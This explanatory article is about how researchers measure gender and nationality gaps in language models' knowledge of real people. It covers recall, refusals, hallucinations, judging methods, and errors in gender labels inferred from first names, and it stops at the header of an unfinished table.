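# Gender and nationality disparities in what language models know about people, and the problem of assigned gender labels

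## What it means for a model to know about a person

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer many questions about real people without looking anything up. Several studies have found that how much they can state about a person varies with the person's gender and country. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state using only its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It excludes anything the model finds on the web or reads in a document that a user supplies.

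Two fictional chemists, Martin Helsby and Andrea Tolvani, illustrate the problem. Both are professors with about ninety papers, cited equally often, and each invented a battery coating that manufacturers now use. Asked about Helsby with web search switched off, a model correctly names the coating, the university where Helsby took a doctorate and a prize Helsby won in 2019. The same model returns no information about Tolvani on the first attempt. On the second, it produces a fluent biography that includes a textbook somebody else wrote and a post at a university where Tolvani never worked.

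### Recall, recognition, hallucination and refusal

The reply that there is no information is a refusal, a category that covers both "I don't know" and declining to answer. The made-up biography is a hallucination, a confident answer that is false. Neither gives the reader a true fact about Tolvani, but a refusal prompts the reader to look elsewhere, while a made-up biography may end the search.

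Recall is the share of questions about people that a model answers correctly. If a researcher asks a model ten questions about each of two chemists, and it gets eight right for Helsby and two for Tolvani, recall is 80% for Helsby and 20% for Tolvani. Recognition is a yes-or-no judgment of whether the model has shown true, specific knowledge of a particular person. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) uses a strict test, in which the answer must contain at least one correct fact about exactly that person that nobody could guess or work out from the question. "Tolvani is a chemist who has published on materials" fails this test. Refusals and hallucinations also fail.

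The two measures can give different results. A model that can name Tolvani's coating and nothing else passes the recognition test, but it scores zero on recall if the questions ask only about birth years and degrees. Li and Shi use one open question for this reason. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) use a different threshold. They count a basketball player or a film as known when the model gets at least two attributes right and as unknown when it gets all of them wrong, and they discard the cases in between.

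### How a model comes to store facts about people

A model learns about Martin Helsby from its training text, not from a record that someone enters. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and each error slightly changes its weights. If enough sentences connect Helsby's name with the coating, the model becomes likely to connect them too.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on artificial biographies. Each made-up person had a unique name and six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. The models first learned general patterns, such as which birthplaces are common. Their performance then plateaued at the best level possible without information about any individual. The models began to link particular facts to particular names only after this plateau, which lasted longer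 when the data contained more people. The researchers tested the models on each person with sentences they had not seen, so repeating a memorised sentence could not explain the result.

Earlier research, which Zucchet and colleagues summarise, suggests how a trained model finds a fact. Early layers combine the parts of a name into one internal representation. Middle layers add facts associated with the name, somewhat like a lookup table, and later layers select the fact that answers the question. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives the example of "Michael Jordan", where the two words together activate one feature, and the weights connect that feature to "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player".

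The same process produces hallucinations. As soon as Zucchet and colleagues' models could state facts about people in their training data, they also made overconfident predictions about people outside it. The order of learning probably helps explain why invented details sound so plausible. A model that has learned nothing about Tolvani has still learned where chemists tend to study and what they tend to write.

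*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) partly explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer questions. Declining is the default, and an internal signal for known entities switches it off. The signal responds to Michael Jordan but not to the made-up name Michael Batkin. When the researchers forced the signal on, the model fairly consistently answered that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur without intervention when a model recognizes a name but knows little else about the person. Scientists whose names appear in many author lists but who are the subject of few articles seem particularly at risk.

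Ferrando and colleagues found similar signals in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. When they strengthened the signal for unknown entities in the smallest version they tested, the model refused almost every question about unfamiliar names, and also a question about a well-known basketball player. So a refusal does not prove that the model lacks the facts.

A model can also store a fact in its weights and fail to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. To see whether it could use the fact, they asked ordinary questions without the passage. The strongest models had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but could not directly answer questions about a quarter to a third of them. Recall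 was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth, but it could directly answer questions about only 63.3% of the stored rare facts, against 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Models could recall many of the missed facts when allowed to reason before answering.

That test doesn't show that the model has stored Tolvani's coating. Every fact in it came from Wikipedia, and 92% of the less prominent researchers whom Li and Shi tested have no Wikipedia article. When a model can't recall a fact about someone like them, it may never have stored it.

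### Why memory still matters when systems can search

Most current chatbots can search the web, and a search might well turn up Tolvani's university page, but they don't search for every prompt. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude determines when to search based on the prompt. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, examined chat histories that users had donated and found searches in 42,273 of 690,754 ChatGPT exchanges, about 6%, though the share has been rising. On the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. These were prompts of all kinds, so the rate for questions about named people could be quite different.

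Searching does not always close the gap either. When GPT-5.3-chat chose to search, its answers averaged 3.50 out of 5 for factual accuracy, up from 2.81 on the same prompts with search disabled. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not improve on that measure. Both models scored higher on the prompts they answered from memory, although some of that difference must come from those prompts being easier. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model that would rightly have declined to answer without search can attempt a wrong answer from noisy or irrelevant pages when it has search. A search for a person with several namesakes can easily return noisy pages.

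What a model remembers can also affect what it searches for. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, found that ChatGPT wrote brands it already knew into its search queries, and that 46% of its brand mentions had no supporting page. Their data cover internet providers and software vendors, but if the same holds for people, a model asked for leading battery chemists would tend to bring up Helsby before it had read any pages.

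Models sometimes draw on memory even when they are given a document about the person. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, gave three models short texts about ordinary people, some of whom had the names of celebrities, and asked for the occupation that the text stated or implied. Where the text gave no clue, GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the celebrity's occupation 17 percentage points more often than when the same text carried an invented name. With job applications that contained little information, a famous name raised leadership ratings in two of the models by 0.22 and 0.28 points on a ten-point scale. These effects are small, and the names belonged to some of the most-viewed people on Wikipedia, so the effects may not extend to less famous people, such as a well-regarded chemist.

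### What a disparity is

A disparity is a difference between group averages. If a model recognises 60 of 100 researchers in one group and 50 of 100 in another, the gap is ten percentage points, but the model fails to recognise 40 people in the first group and recognises 50 in the second.

A gap between women and men, or between two countries, therefore does not explain why a model doesn't know a particular person. Tolvani might be unknown to the model because Tolvani publishes in Portuguese, because the coating carries a company's name, or because most text about a Tolvani is about a footballer with the same name. A researcher could not tell from the gap which of these applies. The researcher also could not conclude that gender or country causes the gap, since the groups may differ in other ways that affect how much text exists about their members.

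Unequal knowledge of real people also differs from stereotyping, which concerns what a model associates with a whole category. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026), for example, examines the gender that models associate with roles such as medical doctor, which does not require asking about real doctors. Unequal treatment of users is another separate problem, such as giving a woman a worse answer than a man who asks for the same advice.

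### What "gender" and "nationality" may record

To compute a gap at all, a researcher has to place each person in a group. A column headed "gender" may hold any of the following, and for Tolvani they do not agree:

- The person's own identity. Tolvani is a man, which a researcher can establish only by asking him.
- The sex recorded at birth. His birth certificate reads "male", but for many trans people this entry and their identity differ.
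- How others perceive the person. American chemists who have seen only his name in print tend to take him for a woman.
- What a public record gives, such as an entry in Wikidata, the open database from which Wang and Song took the genders of their celebrities. Such an entry reflects what an editor entered, whether from an interview or from a guess.
- A label guessed by a tool, usually from the first name. A tool that relies on American records will return "female" for Andrea.

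Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* that names like Andrea and Nicola are usually given to boys in Italy and to girls in Germany. They argue that researchers often conflate identity, upbringing, outward expression and perception, and that nobody can know how often name-based gender labels are wrong without asking the people labelled. Tools that infer gender from names usually have no category for non-binary people.

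Each of these meanings suits some purpose. A study of whether writers pay less attention to people they take to be women may be right to record perceived gender. A claim about what models know about women needs self-reported gender, or at least evidence that the labels used instead come close to it.

Nationality can similarly refer to citizenship, birthplace or country of employment, and these can differ for the same person. Tolvani was born in Argentina to an Italian family, holds Argentine and Italian passports, and works at a Brazilian university. His name is Italian in origin, so a method that infers nationality from names would probably place him in Italy, where he has never lived. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) describes one such method, which prompts a model to recall famous people with the same or a similar name and give their nationalities. Li and Shi group computer scientists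 by the country where they work, so a Chinese citizen on the faculty of an American university counts towards the United States. Their comparison could look different if they grouped the same people by citizenship.

A measured gap can be no more trustworthy than the labels that define the two groups. If a study uses American data to label people by first name, the model's failure to recognise Tolvani is wrongly counted as a failure to recognise a woman. Enough of these mistakes will change the measured gap even though the model hasn't changed. For some names, the labels carry almost no information. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) tested several labelling tools and found that each was right for only 51 or 52% of people with the most ambiguous names. The best possible guesses from those names alone would have been right for only about 55%.

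## How researchers test what a model knows about people

Two studies of the same model can report different knowledge gaps if they question it, mark its answers or label people differently. Researchers can give the model a fact about a person and ask for the name, or give it the name and ask for facts. They also have to decide which answers are right and whether a refusal should count the same as a false answer.

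### From a fact to a name

Rhue, Goethals and Sundararajan (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to identify people from three lists: start-up founders in the Forbes Next 1000, Nobel Prize winners since 1901, and winners of the Oscars for Best Actor and Best Actress from 1929 to 2022. For founders, they gave the company and its industry and asked who founded the company. For prize winners, they gave the year and the subject or award.

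The researchers ran each question five times at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, so the five runs mostly repeat one answer at 0 and vary more at 1. Recall for a person is the share of the five runs in which the model gave the right name, so a founder named in three runs has a recall of 60%. On the Oscar questions, GPT-3.5 failed to give the right name 33% of the time at temperature 0 and 41% at temperature 1.

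Every answer that isn't correct is either a wrong name or a refusal, so:

miss rate = 1 − recall = hallucination rate + refusal rate

Researchers can also use this design to study a model's wrong answers, for example by counting how many are women's names. But one repeated name can dominate the count. GPT-4's wrong answers about the physics prize seemed to include many women only because it kept naming Marie Curie.

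The wording of a question can also reveal the person's gender. "Best Actress" states it, and the name of a company or an industry may hint at it. The design also misses some knowledge, because a model might describe Andrea Tolvani's work well when given his name but fail to name him when asked who invented the coating.

### From a name to a profile

Liu, Elekes and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs*, took the full names of 100,000 physicists from OpenAlex, an open database of academic publications, and gave each name to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They asked each model to write a profile covering the person's research areas, affiliations, main collaborators and major contributions, or to reply "Not recognized". They ran each prompt five times at a temperature of 0.3 and kept the top response.

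The researchers then checked the profiles automatically. A profile counted as recognising the person only if its gender and world region matched the person's record exactly and a text comparison gave a similarity of at least 90 out of 100 for names, collaborators and publications. The match rates were 14.4% for Claude, 10.4% for Gemini and 3.0% for GPT-4o. These rates may cover only the profiles that the models wrote, because the same paper estimates that Claude recognised only 2.8% of the men and a smaller share of the women across the whole sample.

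The gender check can make people with a wrong gender label look less well known to the model than they are. The prompt doesn't ask for the person's gender, so the researchers presumably took it from pronouns or other wording in the profile. If a database wrongly lists Tolvani as a woman and a model writes an accurate profile about "his" battery coating, the profile fails the check, and Tolvani counts as a woman whom the model does not know.

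Liu and colleagues also reversed the test, giving facts about a scientist and asking for the name. With only the scientist's field and affiliations, the estimated chance of a correct name was 26% for women and 27% for men. Adding publications raised it to 47% for women and 42% for men. Men had no clear advantage here, although they did in the name-to-profile test. The margins of error for women were about plus or minus 12 percentage points, so these results can't rule out a moderate gap. Even so, a gap found in one direction may not appear in the other.

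### An open question and a strict judge

In July 2026 Li and Shi published NameRank, a score between 0 and 1 for how widely language models recognise a name. They tested 36 models on 4,685 people, software tools, papers and other named things. They gave the model each name with a short description of role, employer and field, asked it to write about 150 words on what it knew, and told it to reply "unknown" if it didn't recognise the name. For Tolvani, the description might be "a professor of chemistry at a Brazilian university who works on batteries", which distinguishes him from the footballer without mentioning the coating.

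Gemini 3 Flash Preview judges each answer, and a version of it is also among the 36 models tested. It receives the description, the answer and a reference text about the person, which Li and Shi compiled from publication records and similar sources. It applies the strict recognition test from the previous section, so an answer that only repeats the description fails. The judge can use anything it knows to reject a claim, but it can accept a fact only if the reference text or its own reliable knowledge confirms it.

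NameRank is the average of these verdicts:

NameRank = (1/M) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M)

Here M is the number of models (36), and each r is 1 if that model's answer passes and 0 if it fails. If nine models pass for Tolvani, his score is 9/36, or 0.25. Every model has equal weight, however small or little used. A score of 0.25 doesn't show whether a particular chatbot's answer about him passed.

The wording of the question had little effect on the overall pass rate, which stayed between 50% and 53% when Li and Shi tried four versions on a sample of 136 names. About one verdict in ten changed between any two versions, mostly for people near the boundary of being recognised.

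Li and Shi also tried the simpler method of asking models how well they know someone. They showed three models pairs of names and asked each model which one it knew more about. The models' rankings mostly followed how widely known the names were across all 36 models. Among the names that a model demonstrably knew, its ranking was almost unrelated to the scores of its own answers, so asking a model what it knows is a poor substitute for testing it.

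### How to calculate a gap

Suppose a researcher asks a model one question about each of 100 men and 100 women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 10 |
| Refusals | 30 | 40 |
| Recall | 60% | 50% |
| Miss rate | 40% | 50% |
| Wrong answers per question asked | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong answers per question attempted | 14.3% | 16.7% |

Recall differs by ten percentage points, entirely because of refusals. The model hallucinates equally often about men and women if the researcher counts every question. But it attempted 70 questions about men and only 60 about women, and got 10 wrong in each group, so its error rate among attempted answers is 10/70 (14%) for men and 10/60 (17%) for women. Someone who receives an answer about a woman therefore has slightly more reason to doubt it, and would be misled by the true statement that the model hallucinates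 equally often about women and men.

Rhue and colleagues summarise gaps with the demographic parity difference, a common measure in research on algorithmic fairness:

demographic parity difference = |P(correct, for men) − P(correct, for women)|

In the example this is |0.60 − 0.50| = 0.10. The vertical bars remove any minus sign, so the number does not show which group the model does better on, or how good the model is overall. At temperature 0, GPT-3.5 missed about 95% of both male and female founders, with a difference of 0.010. GPT-4 missed about 64%, with a difference of 0.049. GPT-3.5 looks fairer by this measure, but only because it missed almost all of the founders.

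#### The Response Concentration Score

Partly for this reason, Rhue and colleagues propose another measure, the Response Concentration Score. It compares the gender mix of the names a model returns with the mix among the correct answers:

score = √[ (1/K) × the sum over all groups of (1 − |returned share − actual share|)² ]

K is the number of groups. With two groups whose shares add to 100%, both differences are the same size, and the score is 1 minus that difference. If half of the real winners are women but only 40% of the returned names are women's, the score is 0.90.

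The paper gives the range as 1/K to 1, which is 0.5 to 1 for two groups, but the scores it prints for the Nobel list run from 0.030 to 0.046. The formula can produce values that low if the real mix is very uneven. For example, if 95% of winners were men and a model returned only women, the score would be 0.05. About 95% of the winners were in fact men, but so were 92 to 93% of the people the models named, so the scores should be about 0.97 or 0.98. The printed values are much closer to the difference between the shares than to 1 minus that difference, so the table may contain the difference by mistake, though the numbers don't match exactly. The printed scores for the Oscar list, about 0.98, do fit the formula.

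Another weakness of the score is that it doesn't depend on whether the names are right. A model that assigned every Nobel winner to the wrong year would still score a perfect 1.

#### Allowing for citations and career stage

These measures all describe raw gaps. Men in a sample may have more citations or longer careers than the women, and either could explain why a model knows more of them. To estimate an adjusted gap, Liu and colleagues used logistic regression, which models the probability P that a person is recognised:

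P = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = β₀ + β₁ × group + β₂ × impact + β₃ × career stage

Impact stands for citations and number of publications. Group is 1 for men and 0 for women, and β₁ measures how much z differs between a man and a woman who are alike in the other respects. Since β₁ is not in percentage points, the researchers convert it into a marginal effect:

marginal effect = β₁ × P × (1 − P)

Without adjustment, the odds of a correct answer in the example of 200 people are 60 to 40 for men and 50 to 50 for women. The ratio of those odds is 1.5, and β₁ is its natural logarithm, 0.405. At P = 0.5, the marginal effect is 0.405 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10.1 percentage points, which is close to the true gap of 10 points.

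The formula is less accurate when recognition is rare, because it gives the slope of a curve at one point, while the group label changes from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues' unadjusted probabilities for Claude are 0.8% for women and 2.8% for men, a gap of 2.0 points. The formula gives 1.0 point if P is the women's figure and 3.5 points if it is the men's. The paper lists both predicted probabilities, and subtracting one from the other avoids the problem.

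The marginal effect also depends on how well known the people are. The same β₁ of 0.405 amounts to ten points when a model recognises half of the people, but only 0.4 points when it recognises 1% of them, so a smaller gap in a study of obscure scientists does not necessarily mean the model treats the groups more equally.

### How refusals affect scores

Bojie Li, the first author of the NameRank study, ran into the problem of refusals in an earlier benchmark. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on up to 1,400 factual questions, 345 of them about computer scientists. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On one set of hard questions, the older model refused 15% of the time and the newer one 85%. A refusal gets the same score as not knowing the answer, so the newer model may know just as much as the older one. Li says the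 older model's answers make this plausible but don't prove it.

A change in how often a model refuses to answer can also alter a gap between groups. Suppose the model in the table above, with the same weights and stored facts, now attempts every question and gets a fifth of the previously refused ones right. It would have 66 correct and 34 wrong answers for men, and 58 correct and 42 wrong for women. The recall gap would shrink from ten points to eight, while the gap in wrong answers per question would grow from zero to eight points.

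A researcher can discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers, but then the results depend on the size of the penalty. Li used the scores to estimate each model's size. With no penalty, the estimate for GPT-4.1 was about four times the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, which refuses to answer more often. With a penalty of two points for each wrong answer, the estimate for Opus was slightly larger. A study of gaps between groups can avoid choosing a penalty by reporting correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately for each group.

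### People who share a name

A model asked about Andrea Tolvani may accurately describe the footballer when the question is about someone else with that name. Li checked for this risk in a benchmark whose questions specified computer science, after removing some of the names most likely to cause confusion. Using OpenAlex, Li flagged a question if another researcher with exactly the same name worked at a different institution and had at least 100 citations. This applied to 59 of the 345 questions about researchers, or 17%.

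Removing these and 30 other faulty questions changed Li's estimates for the leading models by less than 5%. The effect on a comparison between groups could be larger, because shared names are more common in some groups than in others. After accounting for citation counts, models recognised 22.6% of researchers with common East Asian names and 44.6% of those with distinctive names. Some of this difference may arise because models know less about people with common names, since text about several people with the same name is hard to separate. Some may also come from marking, because a model that describes a namesake fails the test.

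The prompt can reduce the problem by including a description, as NameRank's does, to show which Wei Zhang the researcher means. Liu and colleagues' prompt contains only a name, so a model that describes the best-known Wei Zhang fails for every other physicist called Wei Zhang. Wang and Song found that models reliably matched slightly misspelled celebrity names to the celebrity, so models might also mistake a less famous person for a celebrity whose name differs by a letter.

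Databases also mistake one person for another. Li examined 20 researchers, including a few in computer systems who seemed to be highly cited but hardly known to the models. Most of those few had high citation counts because they were credited with the work of a namesake in a field such as chemistry or medicine. In the hardest group of questions, 16 names did not belong to any computer scientist. If a study adjusts for citations, errors like these make it look as though models lack information about eminent people.

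*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) gives a rough idea of how common the database errors are. In a manual check of 100 OpenAlex authors, 96 had a list of papers that was certainly their own. At the same rate, about 4,000 of Liu and colleagues' 100,000 physicists would have doubtful records. The rate of doubtful records may differ among physicists and is probably higher for people with common names.

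### What counts as a correct answer

Rhue and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its surname matched. Marie and Pierre Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Henri Becquerel, so a model that named only Pierre Curie and Becquerel would also get credit for knowing Marie Curie. The same could happen with married couples or siblings who start a company together. The researchers had people check the automatic matching, which may have caught such cases, but they don't report how many errors the matching made. The models also tended to list several founders when one would have been enough, which gave them more chances to match.

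A model's score also depends on which database supplies the correct answers. In *Remembering Unequally* (2025), researchers had models list scholars' co-authors and compared the lists with two databases. At the loosest threshold for how similar two names had to be, DeepSeek R1 scored 0.33 against OpenAlex and 0.09 against Google Scholar. If a database is less complete for some countries, a gap between countries could come partly from the database.

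#### Strict and lenient judges

When a language model marks the answers, its strictness affects the results. Li and Shi had two other models re-mark a sample of 538 answers. For computer science professors, the pass rate was 58% with Gemini as judge, 62% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 28% with GPT-5.1. The order of the groups stayed the same, but the professors' lead over a sample of less prominent researchers fell from 16 points with Gemini to 10 points with GPT-5.1. These figures only partly support Li and Shi's argument that strictness does not affect comparisons because a stricter judge lowers every group's score by a similar amount. The re-marking did not compare women with men.

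The judge's own knowledge may also favour some groups. No reference text can list every true fact about a person, so the judge can confirm some correct answers only from its own knowledge. A judge with more knowledge about men could confirm more correct answers about men. Li and Shi acknowledge that NameRank inherits the biases of its judge. They measured how strict the judges are, but not how much of the gender gap comes from the judge.

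#### Long answers

An earlier version of NameRank gave higher scores to answers that covered more of the reference text. When Li and Shi asked their questions in Chinese, scores rose noticeably for groups of people with Chinese names. The scores rose because the models wrote longer answers to Chinese prompts, which overlapped more with the reference text, and not because the models showed more knowledge. Under the pass-or-fail rule, switching to Chinese changed no group's pass rate by more than four points.

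Models also gained points under the old rule by repeating details from the question. When Li and Shi added the name of a person's best-known creation to the description, scores went up because the models repeated that name in their answers. Under the current rule, which gives no credit for anything in the description, adding the name changed the score by an average of −0.01 across 11 people.

Software that measures how similar two texts are in meaning cannot replace the judge. Among answers that weren't refusals, those that passed averaged 0.88 in similarity to the reference text and those that failed averaged 0.80, but the two sets of scores overlapped heavily. An invented biography of a battery chemist mentions electrodes, journals and universities, just as a real one does.

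### Invented people as a control

Researchers can include invented people in a test to find the floor, the score a model can reach without knowing anything about the person. A real person's score is evidence of knowledge only if it is above this floor.

The false-positive rate can be high when researchers ask models whether they recognise a name. Wang and Song did this with various names, some invented. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna answered that they recognised a specific individual for 14 to 20% of the invented names. If a model answers yes for 35% of real people and 15% of invented ones, only the 20-point difference is evidence of knowledge.

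Under NameRank's stricter marking, the floor is close to zero. Li and Shi made up researchers, founders and medallists, wrote a description and a reference text for each, and put them through the full test. Invented people scored about 0.01 on average. Invented papers scored 0.06, because a descriptive title lets a model guess something about the contents. A score of 0.05 is therefore above the floor for a real researcher but not for a real paper.

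Neither Rhue and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues describe a control of this kind. A researcher could easily add one to questions about founders by asking who started a made-up company and counting how often the model gives a name.

One overall floor may not be enough for a study of group gaps. Suppose a model claims to recognise 50% of real women and 50% of real men, but also 10% of invented women and 20% of invented men. Subtracting each group's floor leaves 40% for women and 30% for men, a ten-point gap despite the equal raw scores. Detecting this gap requires invented names that match each group in gender and name origin. Li and Shi's sample included only 16 invented academics, too few to estimate separate floors, although a floor of 0.01 or 0.02 leaves little room for a difference between groups. The difference could be much larger in tests that accept a model's own claim to know someone.

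## Gender labels taken from first names

Publication databases rarely record an author's gender, so researchers often assign a gender label based on the author's first name, a method called name-based gender inference. It requires a table showing how often each name belongs to women and to men, a threshold for deciding when a name is clear enough to label, and a rule for names that fall below the threshold.

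### How a name becomes a label

The table's data come from people whose gender is already on record. The US Social Security Administration, for example, publishes the names of American babies by sex and year of birth. *Beyond Binary Gender Labels* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a table with 5 girls and 15 boys named Harry, which makes the name 25% female and 75% male. Genderize.io, a commercial service, draws on records from many countries and covers more than 200,000 names, but outsiders cannot inspect those records. *An Open-Source Cultural Consensus Approach to Name-Based Gender Classification* (Van Buskirk, Clauset and Larremore, 2022) presents an open alternative built from 36 sources that together span more than 150 countries and over a century.

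The threshold turns a percentage into a label. Most tools set it at 50%, so they assign each name its more common gender, as Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023) explain in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*. If 77% of the Leslies in the table are women, the tool labels every Leslie a woman and is wrong about 23% of them. Adding more Leslies to the table does not reduce this error, because the name alone cannot show which Leslies are men.

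A higher threshold produces fewer wrong labels and more missing ones. *Biomedical and life science articles by female researchers spend longer under review* (2026) uses Genderize.io with a threshold of 90%. Names below that threshold go into a "unisex" category, and authors who publish under initials or whose names are missing from the table count as unknown.

Instead of a percentage, some tools return a word. The program gender-guesser looks up each name in a fixed list and returns a category such as "male", "mostly male" or "unknown". Wagner, Rahal and Mills (2026), in *Gender and the Production of Research Impact*, used it to label researchers credited in British case studies of the effects of research. They took the first part of each name that was not an initial or a particle such as "van" or "de", and merged the "mostly" categories with the firm ones, which has the same effect as lowering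 a threshold. For names labelled "unknown", they tried a second program with British data. Coverage, the share of people who received a usable label, was 92.5%.

A researcher can also skip the threshold and count each Leslie as 0.77 of a woman and 0.23 of a man. For a large group of Leslies, this gives about the right number of women but doesn't show which of them are women.

All of these methods assume that the people in the study resemble the people in the table. Suppose the table contains equal numbers of women and men, and 77% of its Leslies are women. A woman in the table is then 77/23, or about 3.3 times, as likely as a man to be named Leslie. In Wagner and colleagues' physics case studies, only 14% of the labelled researchers were women, though that figure itself comes from name-based labels. If physicists have the same mix of names as everyone else of their gender, the odds that a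 physicist named Leslie is a woman are:

(0.14 / 0.86) × (77 / 23) ≈ 0.55

A tool with a 50% threshold would label all of these physicists as women, although only about 35% of them would be women.

### Three names under the same rules

The table below applies two thresholds to the fictional chemists Martin Helsby and Andrea Tolvani, both men, and to Wei Zhang, a female researcher. The percentages are invented.

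| Person | Entry in the frequency table | Label at 50% | Label at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Helsby | 99% male | Male | Male |
| Andrea Tolvani | 97% female | Female | Female |
| Wei Zhang | 60% male | Male | None |

Helsby is labeled correctly either way, but Tolvani is still mislabeled because the American records behind this table strongly associate the name Andrea with one gender. A stricter threshold removes names that are ambiguous in the table, but it keeps names that are clear there and have a different gender elsewhere.

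Some tools accept a country along with the name, and entering Italy would correct Tolvani's label. But publication databases usually list the country where an author works, and Lockhart and colleagues supplied that country to Genderize.io. Tolvani works in Brazil, where Andrea is mostly a woman's name. Entering Argentina, his birthplace, would produce the same wrong label. NamSor, another commercial tool, also uses the surname, so it might identify the name as Italian.

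The name Wei Zhang is ambiguous in gender only because it is written in the Latin alphabet. Lockhart and colleagues point out that 张伟, a man's name, and 张薇, a woman's name, both become "Zhang, Wei" in English-language databases. The two names also differ in tone, but databases usually drop tone marks, so a larger table of romanised names cannot restore the distinction.

Even the characters in a Chinese name don't conclusively indicate gender. *This is Not My Gender*, an online guide to Chinese names, gives the example of Liu Cixin, the male author of *The Three-Body Problem*, whose given name is written with characters more common in women's names.

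At the 50% threshold, the tool labels the woman named Wei Zhang as a man. At 90%, it gives her no label, so she is left out of the comparison, along with many other people who have romanised Chinese names. Because of this selective labelling, in which the tool labels only the easy cases, the people who remain in the study differ from the whole group.

### How often the labels are wrong

The best evidence comes from studies that asked people for their gender. Lockhart and colleagues emailed a survey to people who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals, and 19,924 (about 14%) took part. The researchers ran the respondents' published names through four tools and compared the gender labels with the survey answers. When a tool gave no label, they left that person out, so the results show conditional accuracy, the share of assigned labels that are correct.

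Genderize.io, the most popular of the four, was wrong for 4.6% of the people it labelled. Its error rate was 3.5 times as high for women as for men. Given the sizes of the groups, this works out at roughly 2% of men and 6 to 7% of women. Some smaller groups had far higher rates:

| Group | Wrong labels from Genderize.io |
|---|---|
| Women who had changed their first name | 9% |
| Chinese men | 13% |
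| Chinese women | 43% |
| Transgender people | 57% |
| Non-binary people | 100% |

The last figure follows from the tool's design, which allows only two labels. This limit also explains most of the figure for transgender people, since 92% of those with a wrong label were also non-binary. The error rate for transgender men was 8%.

Chinese, Vietnamese and Korean respondents received wrong gender labels much more often than Indian or Japanese respondents. Women made up 88% of the mislabeled Vietnamese respondents and 76% of the Chinese, but only 46% of the Japanese, so a single correction for "women's names" would not suit all three groups. Large differences between groups remained when the researchers raised the threshold to 99%.

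Sebo, Shamsi and Wang (2026), in *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, tested Genderize.io, NamSor and Gender API on 11,999 marathon runners who had stated their gender when they entered. They took equal numbers of the fastest women and men from races in cities including New York, Paris, Shanghai and Dubai. Without information about nationality, Genderize.io gave a wrong label or none to 2.4% of European runners and 17.3% of Asian runners. The figure for Chinese runners was 26%. NamSor had the fewest errors overall, at 4.8%, compared with 8.0% for Genderize.io and 8.7% for Gender API.

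Sebo and colleagues also applied a stricter threshold to the runners, accepting only labels to which NamSor assigned at least 90% confidence. The error rate among labelled runners fell from 4.8% to 1.1%, but the share of runners without a label rose from zero to about 21%.

The way the researchers split names may have inflated the errors for Asian runners. The Shanghai and Tokyo lists gave each full name on one line, and the researchers treated the first word as the given name. Chinese and Japanese names usually start with the surname, so the tools may have received some surnames as given names, depending on how the organisers wrote them.

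Error rates from studies without self-reports are harder to interpret. *Inferring gender from first names* (VanHelene, Khatri and colleagues, 2024) compared tools on cancer-trial authors. Genderize.io was right for 96.6% of them, while a program using American Social Security records was right for 85.7%. The gap suggests the choice of name table matters. However, the researchers assigned the "correct" genders themselves, partly by automatically matching first names, so a tool could score well by repeating their mistakes.

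Comparing two tools can also reveal errors without asking anyone their gender. Kalhor and Bahrak (2025), in *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs*, had language models suggest names for imaginary people and labelled the names with Genderize.io and NamSor. The tools disagreed on 13.16% of the Persian names and 3.48% of the English ones. When two tools that give only "male" or "female" disagree, at least one is wrong about the name's usual gender, so their error rates for the Persian names add up to at least 13%.

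The researchers also checked 200 names by hand and found that Genderize.io was right for 95% of the Persian names and NamSor for 86%. NamSor was the more accurate of the two in the marathon study, so the best tool for one population may not be the best for another. Most of the disputed names were rare, archaic or new, and the rate might be lower for a sample of living Iranians.

### Language models as labelling tools

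Researchers can also give a language model a name and ask for the likely gender. *Who Gets Counted?* compares models with conventional tools on 10,000 romanised Chinese given names, deliberately including many ambiguous ones. The researchers used records of about 30 million shareholders in Chinese companies to find what share of each name's bearers were women, but they did not have the gender of any individual.

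The labels were scored in two ways. Majority agreement is the share of labelled names for which the tool gave the more common gender. Individual accuracy is the chance that the label is right for a randomly chosen bearer of the name. If 60% of the people with a name are women, the label "female" agrees with the majority but is right for only 60% of them. Individual accuracy has a ceiling because a tool that uses only the name can do no better on average than always choosing the majority gender. The ceiling was 79.7% for the whole sample, and it differed between tools because they labelled different names.

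| Tool | Coverage | Majority agreement | Individual accuracy | Ceiling for the labelled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
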